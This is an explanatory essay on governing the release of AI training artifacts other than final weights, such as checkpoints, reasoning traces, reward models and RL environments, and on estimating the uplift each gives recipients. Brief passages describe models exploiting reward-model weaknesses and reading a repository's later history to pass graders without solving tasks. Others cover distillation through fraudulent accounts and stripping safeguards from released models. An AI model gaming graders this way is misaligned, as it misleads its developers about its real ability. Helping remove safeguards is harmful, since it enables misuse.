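# Governing the Release of AI Training Artifacts Other Than Final Model Weights

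## What a training run produces besides the final weights

A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Most argument about "open" and "closed" AI concerns whether the developer lets anyone download the final weights or keeps them on its own servers and sells access. A training run also leaves behind earlier versions of the weights, worked solutions that other models wrote, records of which answers a judge preferred, models used only to score answers, and simulated workplaces full of tasks. These are called training artifacts, meaning anything a run uses or produces that the developer could pass to someone else. Here the term excludes the final weights.

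After deciding whether to release its final weights, a developer still has to decide separately about the training run's other artifacts. It can keep the weights private but publish a dataset that takes a competitor part of the way to the same model, or release the weights but withhold the tasks it used to train the model to repair software. The main consideration in each case is uplift, meaning the money, time or skill that an artifact saves a particular recipient in reaching a particular capability, given what is already public.

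### Pretraining and the base checkpoint

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra is a convenient example because the company described the training run at length in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and published many of the artifacts. The model has 550 billion weights. In pretraining, the first stage, it learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across 20 trillion tokens of text, including web pages, code, academic papers and legal texts.

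Intermediate checkpoints are weights saved partway through a training stage. NVIDIA worked with checkpoints 25 billion tokens apart, or about 800 over the whole run, and each would fill about 1.1 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Engineers use such checkpoints constantly. To test a new collection of legal data, for example, NVIDIA took a checkpoint of a smaller sibling model at 14.9 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more with the legal data mixed in. Its average score on a legal benchmark rose from 64.6 to 74.7. An outsider with the same checkpoint could test their own data this way without paying for the first 14.9 trillion tokens of training. Researchers also need intermediate checkpoints to study when in training an ability appears, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released thousands for them along with *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

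At the end of pretraining comes the base checkpoint. NVIDIA made its own by merging checkpoints that spanned 500 billion tokens and then training the result a little further on long documents. A base model continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may answer, or it may carry on with "What is the capital of Spain?", as if copying out a quiz. It has most of the knowledge and few of the manners, since nobody has yet put it through the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason at length or refuse. (The line has blurred a little: NVIDIA and the Allen Institute both mix instruction-style examples into the later part of pretraining.)

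A developer who starts from another developer's base checkpoint can skip pretraining, the most expensive stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training its 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Pretraining took about 47 of those days. A base checkpoint also suits someone who wants a model that never learned to refuse requests.

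### Traces, preferences and reward models

Training after the base checkpoint is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses. For a reasoning model, many of the examples contain a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text before the final answer. If the question is what 18 pens cost at three for two dollars, the trace might read, "Eighteen pens make six groups of three. Each group costs two dollars. Six times two is twelve. Check: one pen is about 67 cents, and eighteen of those come to about twelve." A marker then closes the trace, and the answer, $12, follows. Real traces can be far longer. For some of the science problems in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the median correct solution exceeded 16,000 tokens.

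NVIDIA had other developers' models write many of its traces. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote 1.2 million traces for programming problems in Python and another million in C++, and models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and others covered mathematics, web search and software repair. The general SFT stage came to roughly 70 billion tokens, about a third of one percent of the pretraining total. The file is therefore small, and because it is plain text, it can train a model of any size or design, unlike a checkpoint, which is tied to one architecture.

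A preference dataset records which of two responses to a prompt a judge preferred. Suppose a prompt asks how to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. One response is that sunlight bounces off the air and blue light bounces most. The other is that scattering is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength. Both are correct, and the judge, a person or another model, marks the first as better. Each record contains the prompt, both responses and the judge's mark. A developer can train directly on such records, as Ettinger and colleagues did, by making the preferred response more probable relative to the other.

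A developer can also use judges' comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses that no judge has seen. NVIDIA's reward model takes a conversation and two candidate responses, then scores and ranks them. Reward models are mainly used to guide reinforcement learning in place of the judge, but they can also select training data. NVIDIA generated several candidate replies for each turn of its chat examples and kept the one that an earlier reward model ranked highest. Anyone who receives a reward model benefits from the comparisons behind it without collecting any, but also inherits its weaknesses. NVIDIA found that larger and more capable models increasingly exploit these weaknesses, and it built a larger reward model in response.

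### Reinforcement learning environments

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. An RL environment contains the components needed for this process. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, divide the environment into the actions available to the model and the setting that determines their effects. Each task adds a prompt and a grader, the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

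A small coding task might use a fixed version of a code repository containing a calendar program whose date function rejects 29 February 2028, causing two tests to fail. The prompt is a request to fix the bug. The environment supplies the files, an operating system and a command line. The grader reruns the tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The grader for competitive programming in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) is about as simple. It compiles the C++ solution, runs it against the problem's tests, and returns 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less.

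Writing a grader that resists cheating is hard. When a task is built from a real repository, the later history of the code may contain the correct fix, and a model can read it there and score 1 without solving anything. NVIDIA therefore deleted the later history from each repository and blocked the commands that could fetch it over the network. Developers also need many environments. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists 21, with 37 datasets, for the mid-sized model in the same family.

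Outsiders can use an environment to train their own model with RL, to benchmark models, or to generate SFT data by keeping the successful attempts. They don't need to have pretrained a model themselves. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training a strong open model on five task datasets from the data company Surge AI, one at a time, to see what each added.

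The later stages matter much more for some capabilities than for others. The table shows Nemotron 3 Ultra's scores after SFT, after the main RL stage, and after a last stage in which NVIDIA merged the skills of specialist models into the model.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After RL | After last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics (IMOAnswerBench) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.6 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 89.0 |
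| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| Command-line work (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 |
| Difficult web search (BrowseComp) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 |

Someone who obtained only the SFT checkpoint would have nearly all of the final model's ability in olympiad mathematics but less than a third of its score on web search. Intermediate checkpoints are also useful for research. In *Represented but misread* (2026), outside researchers used the checkpoints that the OLMo and Apertus developers published after each post-training stage to trace how each stage changes the way a model reads out what it represents.

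### Distillation, and why a release is permanent

That last stage is a form of distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist teachers and had the student generate its own responses. For each token the student generated, the training signal was the log of the probability the teacher gave that token minus the log of the probability the student gave it. The signal is positive when the teacher gives a token a higher probability than the student does, so training moves the student toward the teacher's choices. This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities. A cruder version, which NVIDIA used with its traces, fine-tunes the student on the teacher's responses and needs only their text.

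Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, read every probability and every line of reasoning, and alter it. With a service, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can log requests, hide the reasoning, close accounts and retire the model.

Distillation has ordinary uses, such as making a small, cheap version of one's own large model. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes these from adversarial distillation, which typically breaks the teacher model's terms of use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which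 yields traces. Others had it grade responses against a rubric, which uses the paid service as a reward model. A developer that withholds a dataset but sells access to the model behind it therefore still lets customers collect similar data from the model's outputs.

A developer can shut off a service, but it cannot recall a file once someone has copied it, even by deleting the original. According to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, an analysis from a European think tank, copies of released weights spread quickly, and thousands of variants with every safeguard deliberately removed are already online. A dataset's effect also survives in the models people train on it. Marda (2024), in *Technical Readout*, a summary of an expert meeting convened by Mozilla and Columbia University, notes that removing a piece of data from a trained model is often difficult and remains a research problem.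 A developer that withholds an artifact can publish it later, so only the decision to withhold is reversible.

### Know-how

Training code, written recipes and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights) are also artifacts. They are easy to overlook because they look like documentation, but they affect how useful all the other artifacts are.

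*Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes two episodes that show how a few paragraphs of text can help other teams train models. About 8 trillion tokens into pretraining, the run became unstable. NVIDIA traced the problem to a reduction in numerical precision that it had made to gain speed, reversed the change, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Any team that reads the account can avoid the same mistake. Later, the company found that a student model learned poorly from its specialist teacher models unless it first had a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on data like the teachers'. The student scored 46.7 on a benchmark of office tasks with this warm-up and 35.3 without it.

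Training settings cost money to find. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. At their price of $2 per processor-hour, the four runs cost about $74,000. Someone fine-tuning the same base model can now use the learning rate they found and train only once.

These artifacts are also more useful together. Marda reports the view that some benefits of openness, including reproducible research, may require code, data and weights together. NVIDIA's release for *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) combines all three. It includes the RL problem set, which would be much less useful alone, along with SFT and RL checkpoints, the SFT corpus, code and a training guide.

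### Reasons to withhold and reasons to release

Developers and governments give three reasons for withholding artifacts, and often don't distinguish between them. One is misuse, since the artifact might help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a student model learns from examples the distiller chooses. But Anthropic inferred it from distillers' incentives rather than measuring it, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping illicit distillation.

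Developers also have commercial reasons to keep training artifacts confidential. Barber and Denain found that some developers build environments in-house partly to hide their training priorities, and that exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared ones. When hackers breached the data supplier Mercor in 2026, Meta suspended its work with the company. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) attributes the alarm to the possible exposure of data selection criteria, labeling protocols and training strategies. Such information is valuable to competitors but need not be dangerous to the public.

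National competition also raises concerns about who holds a capability, regardless of how they use it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, warned in April 2026 that distillation lets foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. CyberScoop reported that three US security agencies later called distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI development strategy. Useful material also flows from China to the United States, since many of the traces used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra came from Chinese open-weight models.

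Reproducible research is the most technical of the three arguments for release. When a developer withholds its pretraining data, outsiders can't tell whether the data contained the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments in which such contamination made meaningless rewards work as well as real ones. An apparent advance in reinforcement learning (RL) may therefore be only an effect of contamination. They released their base model's data, and separate RL data checked against it, so that others could run the experiment without this problem.

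Releasing training artifacts lets outsiders examine what a particular developer did. Published preference data shows which answers a company taught its model to favor, on content moderation for instance, and published training data lets people trace a model's reasoning back to its origins. Releasing base checkpoints also widens access. Most universities, small companies and speakers of less common languages will never pay for a pretraining run, but they can adapt a model from a released checkpoint.

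The same artifact can rank high on one of these reasons and low on another. A simulated spreadsheet program with a few hundred office tasks would help almost nobody cause harm, yet a rival might pay a great deal for it. A base checkpoint is very useful for research and access, but it is also useful to people who want a model without refusals. The jailbreak environment in *Nemotron 3 Super* trains a model to resist prompts that defeat its safeguards. To build it, NVIDIA attacked an early checkpoint of the model and collected the prompts that most often worked. Other developers could use such a collection to harden their own models, and outside testers could use it to check NVIDIA's claims. It has little commercial value, but attackers could use the same prompts against models.

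## How to estimate what an artifact saves someone rebuilding a capability

All of these reasons depend on how much an artifact would save its recipient, which is the difference between what the recipient would spend to rebuild the capability with and without it. The cost of making the artifact is a poor guide to that saving. A developer may have spent five million dollars on a base checkpoint, but a recipient who can already download one just as good saves nothing by getting it.

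Let C(k | S) be the cost of a recipient's cheapest route to a capability k, given S, the stock of everything already public. If a developer adds artifact a to that stock, the uplift is

U(a) = C(k | S) − C(k | S + a)

The capability k should be a test result, such as "at least 75% on AIME 2024" (an American school mathematics competition), because nobody can estimate the cost of reaching "good at mathematics". It should also lie beyond what open-weight models already offer. Once a developer releases its final weights, the model is part of S and anyone can have its abilities for the price of running it, so the other artifacts save nothing toward those abilities. They may still save a lot toward things the final weights don't provide, such as a model that never learned to refuse, the same skill in a much smaller model, or a more capable successor.

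The stock S includes open-weight models, datasets, published recipes and, for practical purposes, any service the recipient can pay for. It keeps growing. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year. An estimate of uplift therefore needs a date, and an artifact often gives the recipient a head start of some months.

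The cost C covers compute, data, staff and failed experiments, as well as the cost of using the artifact. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that RL training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, which is more than developers usually pay for the task itself. Someone who gets the tasks for free therefore still has to pay the larger part of the total cost.

Uplift is never negative, because recipients can ignore a useless file. It also can't exceed C(k | S), because nobody can save more than they would have spent without the file.

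### DeepSeek's training bill

DeepSeek is a good first case because it published separate costs for a base model and for the reasoning model it built on top. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of the whole V3 training run at $5.576 million, including $10,000 of post-training, assuming each H800 processor rents for $2 an hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a further $294,000 for the reasoning model R1, which DeepSeek trained from V3's base checkpoint. That figure includes the cost of R1-Zero, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

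| Step | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3 | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending it to long texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating SFT data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The first two steps produce the base checkpoint and cost $5.57 million of the $5.86 million total for all five. If no comparable base is public, receiving the checkpoint cuts the compute cost of building a model like R1 from $5.86 million to $0.29 million, a saving of 95%. If a comparable base is already public, the recipient would spend $0.29 million either way, so a second base saves almost nothing. DeepSeek put everyone else in this second situation when it published V3's checkpoints.

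The 95% figure varies between models. For Ettinger and colleagues' Olmo 3, pretraining took about 84% of the training time. RL stages can also cost more than R1's did. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a $0.53 million RL stage for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese reasoning model.

A training stage's share of the cost can also differ from its share of the ability. R1-Zero scored 15.6% on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning and 77.9% after it. That training cost $202,000, less than 4% of what DeepSeek spent to reach the final score, but it accounts for most of the score. Only the cost bears on uplift, because a recipient without a base checkpoint can't buy those 62 points for $202,000.

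### Money, time and feasibility

The same number of processor-hours takes much longer for a recipient with fewer processors. The table shows DeepSeek's processor-hours divided by three cluster sizes, assuming the work splits perfectly across processors.

| Processors available | Time to train the base | Time for R1's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (DeepSeek's pretraining cluster) | 57 days | 3 days |
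| 512 (a well-funded start-up) | 7½ months | 12 days |
| 8 (a small group with one server) | 40 years | 2 years |

A large laboratory probably has its own base checkpoint, so another would save it nothing, though it might still pay well for a set of RL tasks or a paragraph about a failed run. The base checkpoint would save the start-up most of a year. The small group can't use it to build R1, because two years is too long and the model wouldn't fit in the server's memory anyway. The training that the checkpoint replaces has the same rental price, $5.57 million, for all three. A single dollar figure would not show these differences, so money, time and feasibility need separate estimates.

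Feasibility depends on skill as well as hardware. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing laboratories prefer SFT to RL because large RL pipelines are hard to build. A file of reasoning traces may therefore help such a laboratory more than a better set of RL tasks. Rebuilding also takes time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a company that instantly understood a rival's innovation would still have to train a new model, which might take three months. A small academic team took seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, from limited public information.

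In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort the people who might misuse an open model into four tiers: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like a developer's own. They add that the tiers can't be judged in isolation, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then run without any skill. The same applies to training artifacts. The small group in the table can't turn a base checkpoint into a reasoning model, but it can download one that the start-up made and gave away. An estimate for the least capable recipient therefore has to include what more capable recipients are likely to build and publish.

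For misuse, the most useful estimate is often how many groups could rebuild the capability only with the artifact. For commercial rivalry, where most competitors would eventually rebuild it anyway, the most useful estimate is how many months the artifact saves them.

### Why the order of release matters

Two artifacts are substitutes if having one reduces the value of the other. For example, the first of two comparable base checkpoints saves $5.57 million, and the second saves nothing. Two artifacts are complements if having one raises the value of the other, as with a set of tasks and the grader that scores them.

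Complements also arise in a less obvious way, because recipients switch routes. Suppose a start-up could license a finished model as good as R1 for $3 million (an invented figure). It would do so rather than spend $5.86 million. Now suppose a developer has two artifacts it could release, a base checkpoint and a post-training package that removes the remaining $0.29 million.

| Artifact | Saving if released first | Saving if released last |
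|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | $2.71 million | $3.00 million |
| Post-training package | $0 | $0.29 million |

If the package is released first, it saves this start-up nothing, because the start-up would still have to spend $5.57 million pretraining a base and so still buys the licence. If the base is already public, the package saves $0.29 million. The savings add up to $3 million in either order, because each release's saving is measured from the cost that remained after the previous one. The order changes only how much of the total each release appears to contribute.

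A developer assessing an artifact should therefore estimate its uplift twice, first given only what is public today, and then given everything else that the developer or its rivals seem likely to publish. The first estimate is higher if the artifacts are substitutes, and the second is higher if they are complements. The order of release doesn't matter much if the two estimates are close, but if they differ widely, the developer is in effect deciding about a package and should also estimate the uplift from the whole package.

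These two estimates can both miss what an artifact saves when it has both a complement and a substitute. For example, a task set may need a particular grader and have an equally good substitute. It saves nothing if it is released first, because the grader isn't available yet, or if it is released last, because the substitute is already out. But if it is released after the grader and before the substitute, it saves as much as such a task set can. A third estimate, which assumes that the complements are public and the substitutes are not, covers these cases.

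### What the compute bill leaves out

DeepSeek's figures understate the cost of developing its models because the final training run is only part of the expense. DeepSeek states that its $5.576 million excludes earlier research and test runs, and it tried out R1's methods on a smaller model before the runs included in its cost figures. For R1's reward models, it also assembled 66,000 preference pairs and 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe, and the cost table has no line for either dataset.

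The cost of the final training run leaves out a large part of research and development compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of the runs behind their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, and for 22.6% and 12.3% at the much smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The estimates are very uncertain, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded.

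Staff costs also matter, but less than compute costs. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on compute for training and research, $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, and $2.9 billion on everything else, including salaries and marketing. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* finds that compute also accounts for most of the spending at MiniMax and Z.ai.

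If DeepSeek's final runs were the same share of its research compute as at those three companies, the $5.86 million would imply a total of between $26 million and $61 million. That is a guess about DeepSeek, but it shows the scale of the correction. The base checkpoint doesn't necessarily save a recipient ten times as much, because the public V3 report describes what DeepSeek learned from many of its experiments. A recipient who pretrains from that report can skip many of those experiments without the checkpoint, so that saving should be attributed to the report.

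The omission can change the split between artifacts as well as the total. Suppose a team can follow a published recipe for pretraining but has to work out post-training itself, and its final runs account for only 9.6% of its post-training spending. Post-training then costs about $3.1 million instead of $0.29 million, and the base checkpoint's share of the total drops from 95% to about 65%. Denain and Wu allow for processor prices from $1.50 to $3 an hour, which moves the base's cost between $4.2 million and $8.3 million but doesn't change the split.

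In theory, a company behind the frontier can copy what works and spend a larger share of its compute on final runs, but how much it saves on experiments is uncertain. MiniMax's share fits this theory but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. I would not assume that a recipient can skip experiments just because someone else has done them.

### A recipe with every part public

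NVIDIA's olympiad release is a harder case because its checkpoints and training data are all public. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, NVIDIA trained two proof-writing specialists, one with SFT and one with RL, each directly from the finished Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nemotron 3 Ultra and the two specialists together scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold threshold.

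NVIDIA had each model search for proofs to 30 problems worth 210 points in total. A model wrote 128 attempts at each problem, checked them, and revised the best ones for up to seven more rounds. Three models from other companies graded the results. The scores for the first two rounds count only proofs that passed the system's own check. The final score also includes the best proof for each problem where none passed.

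| Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 34 | 72 | 162 |
| SFT specialist | 70 | 98 | 165 |
| RL specialist | 47 | 82 | 180 |
| All three together | 91 | 160 | 188 |

After one round, the SFT specialist scores twice as high as the general model, which makes the SFT corpus look like the most valuable artifact in the release. By the end, its lead is three points, less than half a problem. The general model passes the SFT specialist's first-round score in its second round. For a recipient with spare computing time, the SFT training mostly replaces some searching, though in a related test the SFT specialist's 128 attempts per problem took about five times as many tokens as the general model's. The RL specialist starts more slowly but finishes 18 points ahead of the general model.

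The SFT checkpoint's three-point gain and the RL checkpoint's 18-point gain don't measure what each is worth, because the two are complements. In another experiment, NVIDIA gave the system a single round and varied which models wrote the attempts. Doubling the RL specialist's attempts from 128 to 256 raised the score from 135 to 139. Using about the same number of tokens on 64 attempts from the SFT specialist instead raised it to 159, because that model solved problems the RL specialist could not. Someone who already has the RL specialist therefore gains far more from the SFT specialist than its three-point lead over the general model suggests.

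Adding the general model's attempts to those of both specialists changed the score from 159 to 158, so the general model added nothing as a third source of first-round proofs. Yet NVIDIA could not have trained either specialist without it. Removing a part from a finished system shows how much the part contributes when the system runs, but not how much it would save someone building such a system.

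The data files show how much the estimate depends on S. NVIDIA drew the RL set's 9,597 problems from a dataset it had already published, so the new file saves only the work of selecting them. NVIDIA kept problems that Nemotron 3 Ultra solved in one, two or three of four attempts, since a model learns nothing from tasks it always passes or always fails. The file is therefore a complement to this particular model. A much weaker model would fail most of the problems and a much stronger one would pass most of them, so either would need a new selection. The SFT corpus is less tied to one model, because its 414,890 examples could train any model able to handle such long texts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the examples, most of which are checks of proofs rather than proofs. The corpus's uplift is at most the cost of having DeepSeek-V4-Pro write them again.

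None of this gives a dollar figure. NVIDIA used 512 processors for the SFT run and 1,088 for the RL run, but it reports processor-hours only for the competition, which took about 4,800 GB200 processor-hours for six problems. Anyone who wants gold-medal results from these free checkpoints has to pay for a similar search, and that cost belongs in C(k | S + a).

### Marginal risk, and how small steps add up

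People arguing about open-weight models have used a similar comparison for years. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of misuse beyond closed models or existing technology, such as web search. Its test has six steps: name the threat and who would carry it out, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence of what the open model adds, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. Six of the seven misuse studies the paper examined left out part of this analysis.

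Uplift covers only part of that test, because it measures how much easier a capability becomes to obtain, not whether defenders can cope. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools, but a lot from sexualised images of real people, where defence was hard. They were judging the models of early 2024 and expected their conclusions to change as capabilities improved. They also warned that the test doesn't weigh risks against benefits or catch threats nobody has thought of.

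The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the approach in a report required by a 2023 executive order. It counts a risk as marginal only if open weights increase it more than closed models, other technologies, and already released weights each do. The already released weights in the last comparison correspond to the public stock S.

Measuring each release against what is already public can understate the combined effect of many releases, because each one raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $10 million to reach, and ten developers in turn each publish something that cuts the remaining cost by a fifth. The first release saves a malicious group $2 million. The tenth saves only $270,000, so its developer can truthfully report that it added little, but together the ten releases have cut the cost to $1.1 million. The later,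 smaller savings may be more dangerous than the earlier ones, since far more groups can raise $1 million than $8 million.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and argues that companies and regulators need a stable threshold of tolerable risk before they measure incremental risk. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what the threshold should be. The NTIA itself warns that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

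OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows the difference between how capable a model is and how much its release adds to what is already public. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that were already public did about as well, so gpt-oss added little on this test, even though the best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

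A fixed threshold becomes much less useful once other people's releases have taken the cost below it, because a developer that withholds its artifact then gives up the benefits of release and protects hardly anyone. The threshold also works much better if several developers share it. I think a single developer should report both how much its artifact saves compared with using what is already public, and how far the total cost has fallen since a fixed date, with its own release included. The first figure shows how much the developer's decision matters, and the second shows whether releases are gradually lowering the cost further than the field would have lowered it in one step.

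### A checklist

1. State the capability as a test score that no public model reaches, and date the list of what is public.
2. Name two or three recipients, with their budget, hardware and skill. Include what the stronger ones might publish for the weaker ones.
3. For each recipient, find the cheapest route without the artifact and the cheapest route with it, counting the cost of using it. Record money, time and feasibility separately.
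4. Do this as if the artifact came out first and as if it came out last. If it has both complements and substitutes, add the case where only the complements are public.
5. Repeat the sums with experiments, staff and data included, and see whether the ranking of artifacts changes.
6. Add the result to a running total from a fixed date and compare that total with a threshold set in advance.
7. Write down what the estimate predicts, such as "no start-up will reach this score for under $1 million before June without the artifact".

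Some errors are visible in the estimate itself. The saving shouldn't equal what the developer spent or exceed what the recipient would have spent, and it shouldn't be the same for every recipient. The savings from a sequence of releases should add up to the saving from the whole package. Other errors appear only later. If someone reaches the capability at low cost without the artifact, the estimate missed an existing route and overstated the artifact's value. If recipients have the artifact and still can't reach the capability at the predicted cost, the estimate probably left out a complement, often know-how. If they reach it for much less than predicted, the estimated uplift was too low, and the developer should correct the method before deciding on the next release.

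## Base and intermediate checkpoints

A base checkpoint saves its recipient the compute needed for pretraining and much of the work that goes with it. NVIDIA trained the base of *Nemotron 3 Super* on 25 trillion tokens, choosing the first 20 trillion for breadth and the last 5 trillion for quality. To do the same, a recipient would have to collect and clean the text, test different mixtures of it, and find an architecture that trains reliably at that scale. With the checkpoint, they get the result of this work without seeing the text.

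Some researchers value base models because they produce more varied text than finished models, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025). To get an answer from a base model, a user writes the start of a document that would contain the answer, such as a list of exam questions with the first few already solved. Although nobody has trained it to refuse, a base model may still occasionally decline a request, because people decline things in the text it learned from.

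A base model should also be easier to retrain, because a finished model has learned behaviors that new training must overcome. For example, OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to use a message format called harmony, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that they need it to perform at their best. A team that uses another format would have to train this behavior away. But developers don't always start from the base model when they can. DeepSeek trained R1 from a base model. NVIDIA had both versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra but trained its olympiad specialists from the finished one, which could already reason at length.

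### When the final weights are private

Pretraining accounted for most of the cost of R1 and Olmo 3, so a developer that releases its base model but keeps its final weights private can save competitors most of the compute they would otherwise need, unless a comparable base is already public. The base accounts for a much smaller share of the total compute when the recipient does a lot of further training.

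Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor's launch post in March 2026 didn't mention Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi. Moonshot also confirmed it in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, saying Cursor had access through an authorized commercial partnership.

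Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of further training. Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on data that was mostly code, then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks in environments that closely imitate its own product. The table shows scores from Cursor's own test set-up.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
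| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 came within five points of GPT-5.4, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on all three tests. Its largest gain over Kimi K2.5 is on CursorBench. Cursor built that test from its own engineers' coding sessions, so the test favors a model trained for Cursor's product. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repair, may be much smaller than it looks, because Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 in its own set-up, less than a point below Composer 2.

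Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, wrote in a post reproduced by Dataconomy that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the model's compute, leaving 15% for the base. Robinson gave only a ratio, and Cursor had a reason to emphasize its own contribution because critics were accusing it of hiding Moonshot's.

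If both ratios are right, Cursor nearly doubled its own training compute between the two versions. For every unit of compute in the Kimi checkpoint, Cursor added three units for Composer 2 and about 5.7 for Composer 2.5. The checkpoint's share of total compute fell from 25% to 15%, but it replaced the same amount of pretraining both times. A developer deciding whether to release a base checkpoint should therefore estimate the saving in processor-hours or dollars, because the percentage depends on how much further training the recipient does.

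A good base can also reduce the compute needed in later stages. Cursor tested this on a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which it pretrained further with three different amounts of compute. It then gave each version the same small round of SFT and the same RL run. The versions that were better at predicting code before RL earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps. A recipient with a worse base might need more RL to reach the same score, and the estimate of uplift should include that extra compute.

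Kimi K2.5 probably saved Cursor much less than the model cost to pretrain, because Cursor had alternatives. In Cursor's own tests, the finished version of GLM-5, another Chinese open-weight model, beat the finished Kimi K2.5 on all three benchmarks. If GLM-5 was public in time, Cursor gained only the advantage of building on Kimi instead of GLM-5. That advantage may still have mattered to the company, which chose Kimi partly for how efficiently it runs.

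Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its "base model", but people in the field use this term for any model that someone else builds on. The Composer case therefore shows the value of open checkpoints in general. If Cursor started from Kimi's finished weights, Moonshot could not have prevented Composer 2 by withholding a base checkpoint.

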